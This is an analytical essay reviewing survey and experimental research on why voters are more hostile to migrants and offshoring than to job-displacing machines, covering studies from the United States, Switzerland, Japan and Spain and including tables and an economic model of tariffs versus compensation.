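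A college degree raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 20 percentage points compared with no schooling, while needing an interpreter lowered it by 16 points compared with fluent English. Doctors had an advantage of 18.5 points over janitors, and nurses had an advantage of about 9. Respondents also preferred applicants who already had a contract with an American employer, even though those applicants were certain to take a job. Country of origin mattered less. Iraqis were 11 points less likely to be chosen than Indians, but Mexicans did about as well as Germans.

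These preferences hardly differed between Democrats and Republicans, rich and poor, or people in different occupations. Hainmueller and Hopkins conclude that people judge migrants by how they affect the nation rather than by how they affect them personally. In a 2014 review of earlier research, they had also found little connection between people's economic circumstances and their views on immigration.

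However, respondents always had to admit someone, so the experiment measures which migrants people prefer but not how many they would accept. It also can't fully separate economic from cultural motives. Fluent English makes a migrant both more useful to employers and more familiar to neighbors, and people may favor a doctor because doctors are valuable or because they admire hard work.

Beliefs about jobs still affect attitudes. *Labor market concerns and support for immigration* (2020) reports an experiment with a large representative sample of Americans. Respondents who received research evidence that immigration does not harm native workers in the labor market revised their beliefs and became more supportive of immigration, both in their survey answers and in their willingness to sign a petition. So some opposition rests on the belief that migrants take jobs or lower wages, but those respondents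 may have been worried about other people's jobs rather than their own.

Self-interest could also lead people to oppose migrants because of taxes and public services. If low-skilled migrants cost the government money, rich taxpayers should object to them most, especially in states with many immigrants and generous services. Hainmueller and Hiscox found that rich Americans in such states objected less than rich people elsewhere. Poor people there objected more, perhaps because they feared smaller benefits or crowded services. But *Attitudes towards highly skilled and low-skilled immigration in Europe* (Naumann, Stötzer and Pietrantuono, 2018) reports an experiment in 15 countries whose results did fit the tax explanation.

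### Commuters and neighbors in Switzerland

About 1.9 million foreign employees live in Switzerland, and another 400,000 commute from across the border. For *Migrating to stay or commuting to work?*, Schaffer and Spilker (2026) surveyed Swiss voters about both groups, reasoning that the two compete equally for jobs but differ in their social and cultural presence.

In a conjoint experiment, the Swiss preferred foreign employees who lived in Switzerland to those who commuted from across the border. If they had mainly disliked having foreigners around, they should have preferred the commuters, who go home at night. Where a foreign employee lived mattered more than any other feature, and the effect was the same whatever the worker's qualifications, age or country of origin. The researchers attribute the preference to everyday contact with the two groups and to fairness.

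According to AlphaGalileo's *Different acceptance of labour migrants*, a release from the researchers' universities, many Swiss people thought it unfair that commuters earned high Swiss wages while living where things cost less. Their views changed when they learned that commuters pay income tax and can't claim Swiss unemployment benefits.

The two groups may not compete quite equally, since a commuter with a cheaper home could accept lower pay. But the Swiss complained that commuters earned too much, whereas workers afraid of being undercut would complain that commuters earned too little. The preference for residents also fits a concern for the local economy. In the invented town described earlier, migrants who lived there spent their wages in its shops, while wages paid abroad mostly stayed abroad.

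Evidence on the value of contact with immigrants is mixed. In Japan, *Varieties of Public Attitudes toward Immigration* (Kage et al., 2021) found that people with foreign friends were more likely to appreciate immigrants for cultural reasons, while corporate managers tended to favor immigration only for economic reasons. Both groups supported immigration, and neither was thinking mainly about competition for its own jobs.

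### Why the gap may not be about jobs

If fear for their own jobs explains little of voters' hostility to migrants, it probably doesn't explain why they are more hostile to migrants than to machines. Voters may ask whether a migrant speaks the language, pays taxes or belongs in the country, which they don't ask about a machine.

The conclusion is uncertain, partly because voters may worry about other people's jobs and believe that migrants take more of them than machines do. Concern about jobs would then explain the difference in how voters react to migrants and machines, even if they weren't worried about their own jobs. The American information experiment shows that such beliefs can matter, but it did not test beliefs about machines.

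Second, researchers have rarely compared migrants and machines directly. Most experiments that include both foreign and automated competition compare machines with offshoring, not with migrants. A factory in Cambodia raises no questions about language, schools or benefits, so people may react to it less strongly than to migrants, or just differently. Some other studies link fear of automation to anti-immigrant views, but that link doesn't show whether people would rather lose work to a migrant or a machine.

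### Migrants or robots for a labor shortage

A labor shortage would make a cleaner test, because employers can fill empty jobs without replacing anyone. If people still preferred robots to migrants, job loss could not be the reason. Japan is the obvious place to look because its population fell by 4 million in the past decade, and the government expects it to fall by another 40 million over the next 40 years.

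In November 2023, Gigante and Gest (2025), in *Gray Area*, tested whether Japanese voters would accept migrants as an answer to the country's labor shortage. They surveyed 1,000 voters, half of whom first read a passage that used government statistics on aging and labor shortages to argue for more immigration. The other half read nothing. Support for more immigration was 39 percent among those who read the passage and 29 percent among those who did not. The passage raised support by 16 points among city dwellers but did not change it among rural people or those over 65.

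Because the passage argued openly for immigration, some readers may have just gone along with it. In *Countering Public Opposition to Immigration*, Facchini, Margalit and Nakata (2021) presented similar information more subtly, in a reading-comprehension exercise for a large Japanese sample, and attitudes to immigration became more favorable.

Demand for workers can also matter more than migrants' skill. In experiments in England and Japan, people accepted low-skilled migrants for occupations short of workers at least as readily as highly skilled migrants for occupations with little demand. But opposition in Japan has grown despite the country's labor shortage. In late 2025, 59 percent of survey respondents opposed actively accepting foreign workers, up from 46 percent a year earlier, according to Asia News Network's *Survey finds 59% of Japanese opposed to actively accepting foreign workers*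 (2025).

None of these experiments offered people a robot as an option. Good experiments that present migrants and machines as alternative ways to fill a labor shortage seem to be lacking, in Japan and elsewhere. *Globalisation and automation as sources of labour-market competition* (Burgoon, Buzzelli and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds of competition in a European conjoint study, but the study was about support for a common EU unemployment insurance.

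Researchers could test this directly by describing a warehouse that can't fill 40 jobs and asking people whether it should hire migrants, install robots, raise wages or leave the jobs empty, with the cost of each option varied at random. A warehouse would be a better setting than a nursing home, where people may choose migrants only because they want a human being to look after them.

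## Does worry about machines turn into hostility to migrants?

Worry about machines and hostility to migrants often go together, but there is little evidence that one causes the other. American workers whose jobs machines could easily do are somewhat more likely than other workers to want less immigration, and people who worry about automation tend to think worse of immigrants. In most experiments, though, stories and facts about automation did not change people's average views on immigration.

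In theory, misplaced blame can turn worry about machines into hostility to migrants. Wu (2022) argues in *Misattributed blame?* that machines make some workers insecure, but that these workers often misjudge the cause. A plant's move abroad is public, while a machine that takes over part of a job attracts little notice. Many workers also like technology and hear politicians attack foreigners. So they blame migrants and foreign workers and support tighter borders and fewer trade deals, which will do little for them if machines are the problem.

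Such workers may mistakenly believe that foreigners took jobs that in fact went to machines. Or they may know that machines replaced them and still want to restrict immigration, which is not necessarily irrational. In the invented town, fewer migrants would mean less competition for the $28,000 jobs that the replaced workers now need, regardless of why they lost their old ones.

Experiments can help tell the two explanations apart. If people mistakenly blame foreigners for the effects of automation, telling them the real cause should make them less hostile to foreigners. If they already know the cause and want restrictions anyway, telling them should change nothing, or should increase their demand for restrictions by reminding them of the threat.

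### Automation risk in the 2016 election survey

Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large, nationally representative survey. It did not classify occupations finely enough, so Wu read respondents' own descriptions of their work and matched them to the government's detailed list of occupations. Someone who wrote "server, wait tables" counted as a waiter. A special education teacher could belong to four categories, from preschool to secondary school, so Wu averaged the four risk scores. Wu categorized 2,652 of the 2,701 people who described a current job.

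The risk scores came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked with machine-learning researchers to judge from task descriptions whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments to estimate the probability of automation, from 0 to 1, for other occupations. Jobs that need creativity, social skill or delicate handling score low, so a fashion designer is safer than a court clerk. Recent AI would change many of these scores, but respondents in 2016 had no better forecast.

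Wu then estimated how the scores relate to opinions with an ordered logistic regression, a method for answers that fall in a natural order. Its core is

log [P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = βR + controls − c_k

where Y is the answer on a scale that runs from wanting many more immigrants to wanting many fewer, k is any point on that scale, R is the risk score and c_k is a threshold for each point. If R rises from 0 to 1, the odds of a more restrictive answer are multiplied by e^β. The controls include education, age, gender, income, party, nationalism and ethnocentrism, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own ethnic group than toward others. They also include imports in the worker's industry, the share of foreign-born people in the district and how easily the job could move abroad.

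| Attitude | All workers | Workers in jobs sheltered from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Wants less immigration | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| Opposes free trade agreements | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Wants the government to discourage offshoring | 1.22 | 1.73 |

*How many times higher the odds of each attitude are at a risk score of 1 than at a score of 0, calculated from Wu's coefficients with all controls. The 1.22 could be due to chance.*

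These effects are modest. If 45 percent of workers in the safest jobs want less immigration, an odds ratio of 1.58 implies that 56 percent of those in the riskiest jobs do. Few pairs of workers differ that much in risk, and going from a score of 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the share from 45 to about 52 percent. Going from the lowest to the highest risk score has about the same effect as moving one and a half points toward the Republicans on the survey's seven-point party scale. Seventy percent of respondents wanted the government to discourage offshoring, which left little difference in opinion for the risk score to explain.

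The scores measure the jobs, and the survey did not ask workers what they thought was threatening them. When Wu added the controls, the coefficient for immigration fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the coefficient for trade fell from 0.75 to 0.32. Much of the raw link therefore reflected other differences between people in safe and risky jobs, and some of what remains may reflect differences the survey did not measure.

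Jobs that machines can do are often jobs that foreigners can do too, so workers at risk of automation might be hostile to foreigners because foreigners really do threaten their jobs. To test this, Wu looked only at workers in jobs sheltered from trade, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found that the link between automation risk and hostility to foreigners was at least as strong among them. For trade, this is the best evidence in the study that people mistake the cause, since a tariff would do little to protect a waiter's job. But these workers may oppose trade because they worry about the country's factories and not their own jobs, just as many people judge immigration by its effect on the nation.

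The test is much weaker for immigration, because a restaurant cannot move abroad but can hire migrants to wait tables. Two studies of European samples that Wu cites, by Owen and Johnston and by Kaihovaara and Im, are another reason for caution. Both found that the effect of technological risk on attitudes to globalization depended on how easily the job could move abroad. Wu looked for the same pattern in the American data and did not find it, though the European studies measured risk differently, by how routine a job is.

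Wu also used a measure of how automated each occupation already was, based on ratings by workers in the job and by experts. Workers in highly automated jobs were no more hostile to immigration than others, and they were friendlier to trade. Wu suggests that these workers kept their jobs through automation and perhaps benefited from it, since machines may have made their firms more competitive. But among about 990 people who were unemployed or had left the labor force, those whose last job had been highly automated were more likely to oppose both immigration and trade agreements. That fits the idea that people who lose out to machines turn against foreigners, but the survey did not record why respondents had stopped working, and some may have left to raise children or because they were ill.

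### Twelve studies of worry

Wu's scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether workers are worried. The psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz measured that worry in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), which reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants.

Seven of the studies used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, dating from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers viewed immigrants more negatively. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, this held after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worry about other threats to jobs, such as inflation, unions and companies sending work overseas. The surveys also show that the link is older than the campaigns against globalization in the 2010s.

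Four more studies, some of them experimental, linked worry about automation to support for restrictive immigration policies. To explain the link, the researchers measured two kinds of threat that people may see in immigrants. A realistic threat is competition for jobs, money or public services, while a symbolic threat is to a group's values, identity or status. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether immigrants should receive the same health benefits as Americans, or whether immigrants' moral and religious beliefs fit with those of most Americans. People who worried more about automation tended to see more of both threats, and people who saw more of these threats tended to support restrictions more.

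Only realistic threat, the perceived threat to jobs and resources, fits the idea that people mistake the cause of job losses. Someone who thinks immigrants have the wrong values has not made an error about who took a job. Automation may upset people's sense of their place in society, leading them to defend it against newcomers. Some people may also dislike change in general, including both machines and migrants. Adjusting for ideology reduces this confounding but probably doesn't remove it.

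The last study asked participants to decide whom a company should lay off to cut costs. In one version, the company was restructuring and shrinking some departments. In the other, it was adopting technology that would automate many tasks. Participants chose what percentage of each kind of worker to dismiss, and they dismissed a larger share of immigrants when the company was automating.

Here participants could not have mistaken the cause, because the story stated it. The result favors the view that people know machines are the cause and still put foreigners last. But participants may have assumed that immigrants did the routine work that the new technology would take over. The study also shows how people would share out losses within a company, not whether they want a country to admit fewer migrants.

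### When the story names the machine

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, used an experiment to test whether cues about technology increase demand for limits on foreigners. Reading that technology displaces workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Average support for these limits did not change.

This is the clearest evidence that people may want to restrict foreigners even when they know that machines are the cause. Wu argues that people like technology too much to want to stop it, so they look for other ways to protect workers at home and favor limits on whichever group their party finds objectionable. Support for limiting technology rose, but Wu reports that respondents remained reluctant to endorse such limits, so support presumably started low.

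The partisan pattern may not hold generally. In Di Tella and Rodrik's garment-plant survey, the technology story raised support for import limits mainly among Trump supporters, while in Wu's experiment Democrats turned to tariffs. The garment-plant survey didn't ask about limiting immigration, which may explain part of the difference, because Trump supporters who wanted to restrict foreigners could do so only through imports.

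Ladreit asked respondents to rate both tariffs and immigration limits and found no partisan split. Among Republicans, naming automation as the cause of the layoffs changed combined support for the two measures by 0.01 standard deviations, and the effect among Democrats and independents was not reliably different. The partisans in Wu's experiment may have reacted to the layoffs rather than their cause, since Wu's control group, unlike Ladreit's, did not read about any layoffs.

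Ladreit also tested whether worry about machines spreads to foreigners. Reading the automation story worsened people's views of technology's effect on American jobs by 0.08 standard deviations, but not their views of its effect on their own jobs. It did not change their views of globalization's effect on American jobs or on their own. If worry about machines easily turned into worry about foreigners, views of globalization should have worsened at least a little.

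### Facts that change beliefs but not policies

Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three experiments by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT. She tested whether telling people about automation would soften their views on immigration and trade, as it should if they wrongly blame migrants and trade for jobs lost to machines. Evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs did not change respondents' views on either, or make them more supportive of retraining programs. Raising awareness of automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization," Zhang said in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

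According to Ladreit, the information corrected what Zhang's respondents believed about how much automation threatens American jobs. But their policy views did not change, which Zhang took as a sign that "right-wing populism is not only an economic story." People may feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers for reasons that have little to do with jobs.

This is evidence against the idea that voters are hostile to migrants because they misjudge how machines affect jobs. It isn't decisive, because people can learn about one cause of job loss without changing their minds about another. Someone who thinks migrants take a million jobs and machines half a million could learn that machines take five million and still believe the same about migrants. The American information experiment described earlier did make people more supportive of immigration, but it gave them facts about migrants,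 not machines.

Telling people about the benefits of trade can make them more protectionist. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, ran survey experiments on Americans between 2018 and 2022. Telling people that trade had cost factory jobs raised support for limits on it. But telling them that trade creates jobs in other industries or lowers prices also led them, especially Republicans, to choose more protectionist policies. Mentioning trade at all may have reminded them of what they disliked about it.

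Zhang's results also fail to support the other account, in which people who fear machines restrict foreigners as a substitute. If that were right, making automation more alarming should have raised demand for limits on immigration, but it didn't. The simplest interpretation is that most people's views on migrants have little to do with machines, whether or not they understand what machines do. However, Golin and Rauh, whose own experiment is discussed below, call Zhang's study inconclusive on how information affects policy views.

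### People who say a robot took their job

Null results for the whole public could hide a reaction among people already hurt by machines. Ladreit asked respondents whether they had ever lost a job to a robot or a foreign worker, and compared support for limits on immigration and trade between those who had and those who had not.

| What the article said about the layoffs | Lost a job to a robot: immigration limits | Lost a job to a robot: tariffs | Lost a job to a foreign worker: immigration limits | Lost a job to a foreign worker: tariffs |
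|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cause | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Automation | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Automation, after information on how effective the US government is | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

*Extra support for each measure among people who reported such a loss, in standard deviations, from Ladreit's estimates.*

When the article gave no cause for job losses, people who had lost a job to a robot were much more in favor of limiting immigration than people who had not. When it named automation as the cause, the difference shrank enough that it could be due to chance. Ladreit concludes that misperceptions about why jobs were lost explain part of the hostility to trade and immigration that follows the arrival of robots.

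That conclusion is plausible, but the fall in the estimate from 0.42 to 0.16 does not by itself show that naming the cause made a difference. The drop of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.18, calculated from the reported statistics. If naming the cause had no effect, a change of at least 0.26 in either direction would occur about one time in seven. Counting both groups that read about automation lowers the corresponding chance to about one in sixteen, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard.

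Respondents who said a robot had taken their job were not blaming a foreigner for that loss, or they would have reported losing the job to a foreign worker. Yet in the group that read about layoffs with no stated cause, those who named a robot were at least as hostile to immigration as those who named a foreigner. They seem to know that machines hurt them and to want to restrict foreigners anyway.

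Ladreit's interpretation could still be right if workers are mistaken about other people's layoffs. Someone who lost a job to a robot years ago may still assume that the next company to lay people off is replacing them with foreigners, until they read in the article that it is buying machines. Naming the cause would then correct their belief about that company, but it is unclear whether it would also change how they vote, since real layoffs seldom have a single stated cause. Among people who had lost a job to a foreign worker, naming automation did not change the extra support for immigration limits.

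### Could robots make people less prejudiced?

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, argue that thinking about robots can instead reduce prejudice. Psychologists have long found that people treat others better when they see them as members of a shared group. Robots are so unlike people that thinking about them may make differences of race, religion or nationality look small, and so make people feel closer to all humans. They call this feeling panhumanism, and they tested the idea in six studies with 3,312 participants.

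In the first study, 181 Americans rated how anxious they felt about robots and about four out-groups, including immigrants. People more anxious about robots were less anxious about the out-groups, less likely to refuse them as neighbors and less prejudiced against immigrants. The correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.25.

This seems to contradict the seven surveys of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, in which people who worried more about automation had worse attitudes to immigrants. The studies asked different questions, since being anxious about robots is not the same as believing that automation harms workers. The statistical method may also explain part of the difference. Before running their regressions, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from that person's answers, to correct for some people's tendency to rate everything highly. Someone who rates robots above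 their own average must then rate something else below it, which pushes correlations between the ratings toward the negative. The adjusted ratings measure which group worries a person more, which may well be robots for some people and immigrants for others, even if the most anxious people worry about both.

In the second study, an experiment, 323 participants who passed attention checks read either an article saying that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or one saying that this was largely a myth. Those who read about rising automation named fewer out-groups that they would not want as neighbors, an average of 0.38 out of four against 0.59, and reported less anxiety about out-groups. Both effects were small and only just reached statistical significance. Because there was no neutral article for comparison, the result could also mean that reassurance about robots made people more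 prejudiced.

Later studies dealt with some of this. In the third, a subtle reminder of robots in a questionnaire made people more accepting of out-group members as leaders and family members. In the fourth, it made white participants pay people more equally in an economic simulation. The last two found that the reminder reduced prejudice by making people feel closer to humanity as a whole.

Jackson and colleagues do not claim that robots always have this effect. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* reports that they also found more prejudice in the countries that are automating fastest. They explain the difference by how people experience automation. When it is abstract and eliminates jobs gradually, because firms do not replace people who leave, workers feel more competition with no obvious cause and turn on one another. When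 people see a robot take a human's place, they are more likely to feel that all humans are on the same side.

If that is right, misplaced blame should be strongest where machines are hardest to see, as the theory of a mistaken cause also predicts. But the experiments measured prejudice, not support for immigration limits. A person may be happy to have an immigrant as a neighbor and still think the country admits too many immigrants.

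### Learning about one's own risk

In most of the experiments above, people learned about automation in general or about one company's layoffs. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told people about their own line of work. They surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022 and first asked the workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent.

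About half of the respondents then saw how their answer compared with the average answer from workers in their occupation in an earlier survey. The comparison was good news for some and bad news for others. The figure was an average of workers' guesses, not a measurement of risk. Even so, half of those who saw it read that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, though this attribution made little difference.

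Workers who received bad news wanted more from the government. If the figure was 50 to 100 points above their own guess, they wanted an average income tax 4 points higher and a universal basic income more than twice as large. They were also more inclined to join a union and more likely to place themselves on the political left, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation.

So fear for one's own job can change policy views, and in Golin and Rauh's experiment it increased support for redistribution. They contrast their findings with Ladreit's, where people came to worry more about American jobs in general but not about their own. That difference can't fully explain the results, because by Ladreit's account Zhang also told people about the risk to their own jobs and found no change in their views on redistribution. Golin and Rauh asked about taxes and benefits in much more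 detail and tailored the figure to each occupation, and either choice may have helped reveal an effect.

The survey did not ask about immigration or trade. Workers who wanted higher taxes after the bad news might also have wanted fewer migrants, so the experiment can't show whether demand for redistribution replaces or accompanies demand for restrictions. The shift to the left is a hint that demand for redistribution may replace demand for restrictions, at least among people who have just learned that a machine threatens their job. That would make it harder to explain why some studies find that places with many robots vote for the radical right.

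## Are machines blamed less because no foreigner gains from them?

In surveys, people react to competition from machines much as they react to competition from workers in their own country, and more strongly to competition from workers abroad. Foreigners' gains therefore seem to explain a good part of the gap between reactions to machines and to foreign competition. It is less clear why people dislike those gains. They may resent the foreigners who receive them, or they may want the work done at home, whoever does it.

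JD Vance, the American vice president, described a future in which two-legged robots help American workers. The economist Justin Wolfers illustrated the first possibility by asking what if the robot "was named José and was a person"? According to UnHerd (2025), Wolfers thought Vance would then find that future horrific.

### Resenting foreigners or wanting work at home

Many voters see migrants and foreign workers as an out-group, people who are not their own. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, an early draft of their 2025 study, that offshoring makes people angry because, unlike automation, it benefits an out-group. Many people think groups compete for a fixed amount of jobs and status, so a gain for foreigners looks to them like a loss for natives. The political scientists John Sides, Michael Tesler and Lynn Vavreck summed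 up the feeling behind Donald Trump's support in 2016 as "People in my group are losing jobs to that other group."

Machines have no nationality or intentions, so it is hard to think of them as a rival group. The people who gain from machines are scattered, and many are fellow citizens.

Economic nationalism is the wish to keep production and jobs in one's own country, whether or not one gains personally. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, trace it to concern for compatriots and to the belief that a self-sufficient country is safer from foreign pressure. Economic nationalists in this sense do not always want tariffs, and may favor open markets for industries in which their country leads.

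Economic nationalism and hostility to foreigners often go together, but they have different implications. Someone hostile to foreigners has a reason to object to José, but an economic nationalist has no special reason to, because José would work in an American factory and make American goods. An economic nationalist should also mind imports from a friendly country as much as imports from any other. So economic nationalism may help explain why voters want tariffs, but it can't explain why they are more hostile to migrants than to machines, since both work inside the country.

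### Why a nationalist might spare the machines

Chaudoin and Mangini built a model to explain why voters who want to stop imports don't also want to stop machines. It begins with a change that makes a country richer by an amount A but harms some of its people, either because firms move production abroad or because they adopt new technology. The winners (W) and the losers (L) each start with income I. The government can block the change with a measure of strength p, such as a tariff or a limit on machines. It can also take an amount t from the winners and give it to the losers. The two groups end up with

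H_W = I + αA(p) − t

H_L = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

Here α is greater than 1, so the winners gain more than the country as a whole does, and the losers lose. If the winners gain 100 and the losers lose 80, A is 20 and α is 5. Blocking reduces A, so it reduces both the gains and the losses. ℓ(t) is the part of the transfer that reaches the losers. It is less than t because raising taxes and paying benefits wastes some of the money, and the waste grows with the size of the transfer.

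In the paper's worked example, I is 10, α is 1.25, A(p) is 10 − p² and ℓ(t) is the natural logarithm of t + 1. If the government does nothing, the winners end up with 22.5 and the losers with 7.5. Suppose a citizen wants to raise the losers to 9. Transfers alone would take about 3.5 from the winners, while blocking alone would take 7.5, because the winners lose 5 for every 1 the losers regain. Transfers take less from the winners for each extra unit the losers gain until t reaches 4, after which less than a fifth of each extra unit transferred reaches the losers.

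Chaudoin and Mangini use the term "cosmopolitans" for citizens who care only about incomes. Such citizens would first use transfers to help the losers, and would block imports or machines only if they wanted to do more for the losers. They would respond to both in the same way.

Nationalists also care about the trade balance. The model describes a country like the United States, which imports labor-intensive goods and exports technology and capital-intensive goods. Blocking imports saves jobs and makes the country more self-sufficient, so nationalists choose more of it than cosmopolitans would. Blocking machines also saves jobs, but it weakens an industry in which the country leads, so nationalists prefer to allow the machines and compensate the workers.

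In the invented town, when the plant buys from abroad, the savings exceed the workers' losses by $120,000 a year, but the country imports $1 million more. A tariff would cancel both effects. Nationalists who would give up more than 12 cents to avoid a dollar of imports would prefer the tariff, even if compensation reached the workers without waste. If the plant leases American machines instead, there are no extra imports to avoid, and restricting the machines would only lose the $120,000. But if the machines are Chinese, much of the $1 million goes abroad, and nationalists would again have a reason to block them.

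Blocking and compensation are substitutes in the model. A tariff that saved thirty of the forty jobs would leave only ten workers who needed help, so voters who choose tariffs want less compensation. Chaudoin and Mangini use this to explain why the backlash against trade did not become a demand for a larger welfare state. They doubt that voters turned to tariffs because they had lost faith in compensation, since populists also did well in European countries with generous welfare states.

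The model also suggests why populist politicians campaign against imports. Their nationalist supporters agree about stopping imports but have mixed feelings about stopping machines.

This explanation depends on voters seeing automation as a national strength. That is a reasonable view of American software, but many factory robots come from foreign manufacturers, such as Fanuc of Japan. An American nationalist who knew this would have less reason to protect those robots.

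### Four stories about a car plant

Chaudoin and Mangini tested the model in a vignette experiment in September and October 2020. The Journal of Politics published the study in 2024 as *Robots, Foreigners, and Foreign Robots*. The 2021 working paper reports results for the 3,154 American adults who passed attention checks, about half of those recruited.

All participants read an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In two versions, machines replaced the workers. One credited the technology to American firms and showed the headquarters of Cisco, and the other credited it to firms in Europe and Asia and showed the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese company. In the other two, General Motors moved the jobs to another American state or to another country.

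Respondents then rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with higher unemployment benefits, higher tariffs on cars, and limits on companies replacing workers with automation. Everyone rated all three measures, whichever story they had read. This avoids a weakness of the garment-plant survey, which did not ask about limiting automation. Because the model is about the mix of responses, the researchers calculated each measure's share of a person's total agreement.

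| Who takes over the work | Limit automation | Raise tariffs | Raise benefits | Total agreement (out of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines from American firms | 28.2 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 180 |
| Machines from foreign firms | 30.5 | 32.0 | 37.4 | 182 |
| Workers in another American state | 29.4 | 32.8 | 37.7 | 182 |
| Workers abroad | 29.8 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 192 |

*The first three columns give each measure's share of total agreement, in percent. All figures are for the October respondents, calculated from the regression estimates of Chaudoin and Mangini.*

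As the model predicts, benefits had the largest share when the machines were American and the smallest when the new workers were foreign. When the machines were foreign rather than American, the share for limiting automation rose by 2.3 points and the share for benefits fell by 2.1, both statistically significant changes. When the jobs went to another state rather than abroad, people gave more weight to benefits and less to tariffs, also as predicted, but these shifts were only about 1 point each and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the story about workers abroad raised support for every measure, which may have hidden changes in how people divided their support among them.

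All these effects are small. For someone whose three ratings add up to 180, a 2.3-point shift in the share is about 4 points on one of the 100-point scales. The share for benefits differed by about 13 points between strong Democrats and strong Republicans, roughly four times the largest gap between any two stories.

The results are also weaker evidence for substitution than they look. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so greater support for tariffs lowers the share for benefits even if support for benefits hasn't changed. Multiplying the average shares by the average totals gives a rough estimate of support for each policy. By that estimate, support for benefits was about 69 points when the jobs went to another state and 70 when they went abroad. People seem to have increased their support for tariffs without reducing their support for benefits, much as the Spanish respondents supported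 the same help whatever the cause. Substitution is more plausible for machines. When the machines were foreign rather than American, support for limits on automation rose from about 51 to 55, and support for benefits fell from about 71 to 68.

The experiment shows that the nationality of the machines matters a little, but not why. The working paper's main results do not compare nationalists with cosmopolitans, although under the model only nationalists should treat the stories differently. Hostility to an out-group would produce the same result, because Alibaba is a foreign company that gains when Americans lose their jobs. Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that nativism plays a large role, since white and non-white respondents reacted similarly. But the reactions tended to be larger among white respondents.

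### Do voters have to be mistaken?

If this account is right, voters can prefer tariffs to limits on machines even when they know what destroyed the jobs. Chaudoin and Mangini make this point against the thesis of misplaced blame, arguing that people usually understand what affects their own work. Their respondents were told the cause of the job losses in an article and again in a summary just before the questions, yet their answers still depended on whether the machines were American or foreign.

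People who had just read that American machines caused the layoffs still gave tariffs a larger share than limits on automation, 32 percent versus 28 percent. This result supports the objection more strongly than the differences between the stories do. These readers may have wanted tariffs for reasons unrelated to the article, or seen them as another way to protect workers, as Wu argues about the partisan experiment described earlier.

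However, when the researchers asked at the end what had caused the layoffs, only 63 percent picked the right answer from four options. Some of the rest may not have taken in the cause. People may also know why one plant cut jobs and still be wrong about the country as a whole, the kind of mistake that *Misattributed blame* describes. So ignorance may still contribute to the preference for tariffs, even though it isn't needed to explain it.

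### Rivals from the same country

If machines are blamed less because no foreigner gains from them, people should react to a rival from their own country about as mildly as they react to a machine. The car-plant experiment supports this. Total agreement with the three measures was 12 points higher when the jobs went abroad than when American machines took them, and this gap was about 9.5 points smaller when the jobs went to another state instead. In the Spanish survey, support for stopping the company was about 11 points higher for Chinese workers than for robots at a Spanish site, and this gap was 9 points smaller when the new workers were Spanish.

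In both countries, about four fifths of the gap between reactions to foreign workers and to domestic machines appears only when the workers are foreign. The samples were modest, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but it is reassuring that two differently designed surveys produced similar proportions.

Concern about the total number of US jobs would not produce this pattern. Moving work from Michigan to another state leaves that total unchanged, while replacing workers with a machine may reduce it. People concerned about the total should therefore have objected more to the machine, but they did not.

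The American survey may understate how much respondents minded a company moving between states, because they could not choose to stop the move. Most of them also lived outside Michigan, and some may have liked the idea of jobs moving to their own state. The Spanish survey did let people stop the move and still found little difference between Spanish workers and robots.

Chaudoin and Mangini cite the economist Adam Posen, who estimated that for each American factory job lost to Chinese competition, about 150 people lost jobs in other industries to shocks that felt similar. He said those 150 people received less than a hundredth of the public mourning. On this view, job losses attract little attention unless foreign competition causes them.

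However, people don't treat losing jobs to machines as quite an ordinary misfortune. In the survey by Baccini and colleagues, 3,505 Americans imagined that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that politicians should prevent the layoffs. Compared with layoffs caused by bankruptcy, agreement was 1.42 points higher when the cause was offshoring and 0.85 points higher when it was new technology.

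If only foreigners' gains mattered, respondents should have reacted similarly to technology and bankruptcy. Instead, technology had 60 percent of the effect of offshoring, probably because companies choose to automate or move abroad but seldom choose to go bankrupt.

### Is it resentment?

The same survey asked what kind of leader would be best at preventing such layoffs. Support for leaders who ignore rules, use force or help their own constituents at others' expense was 0.23 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when offshoring caused the layoffs than when bankruptcy did. Technology produced almost no increase over bankruptcy. Baccini and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the effect of offshoring. People may think that only drastic measures can stop a company from leaving, they may resent the foreigners who gain, or they may want a strong leader when events seem out of control. The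 published study does not test these explanations against one another.

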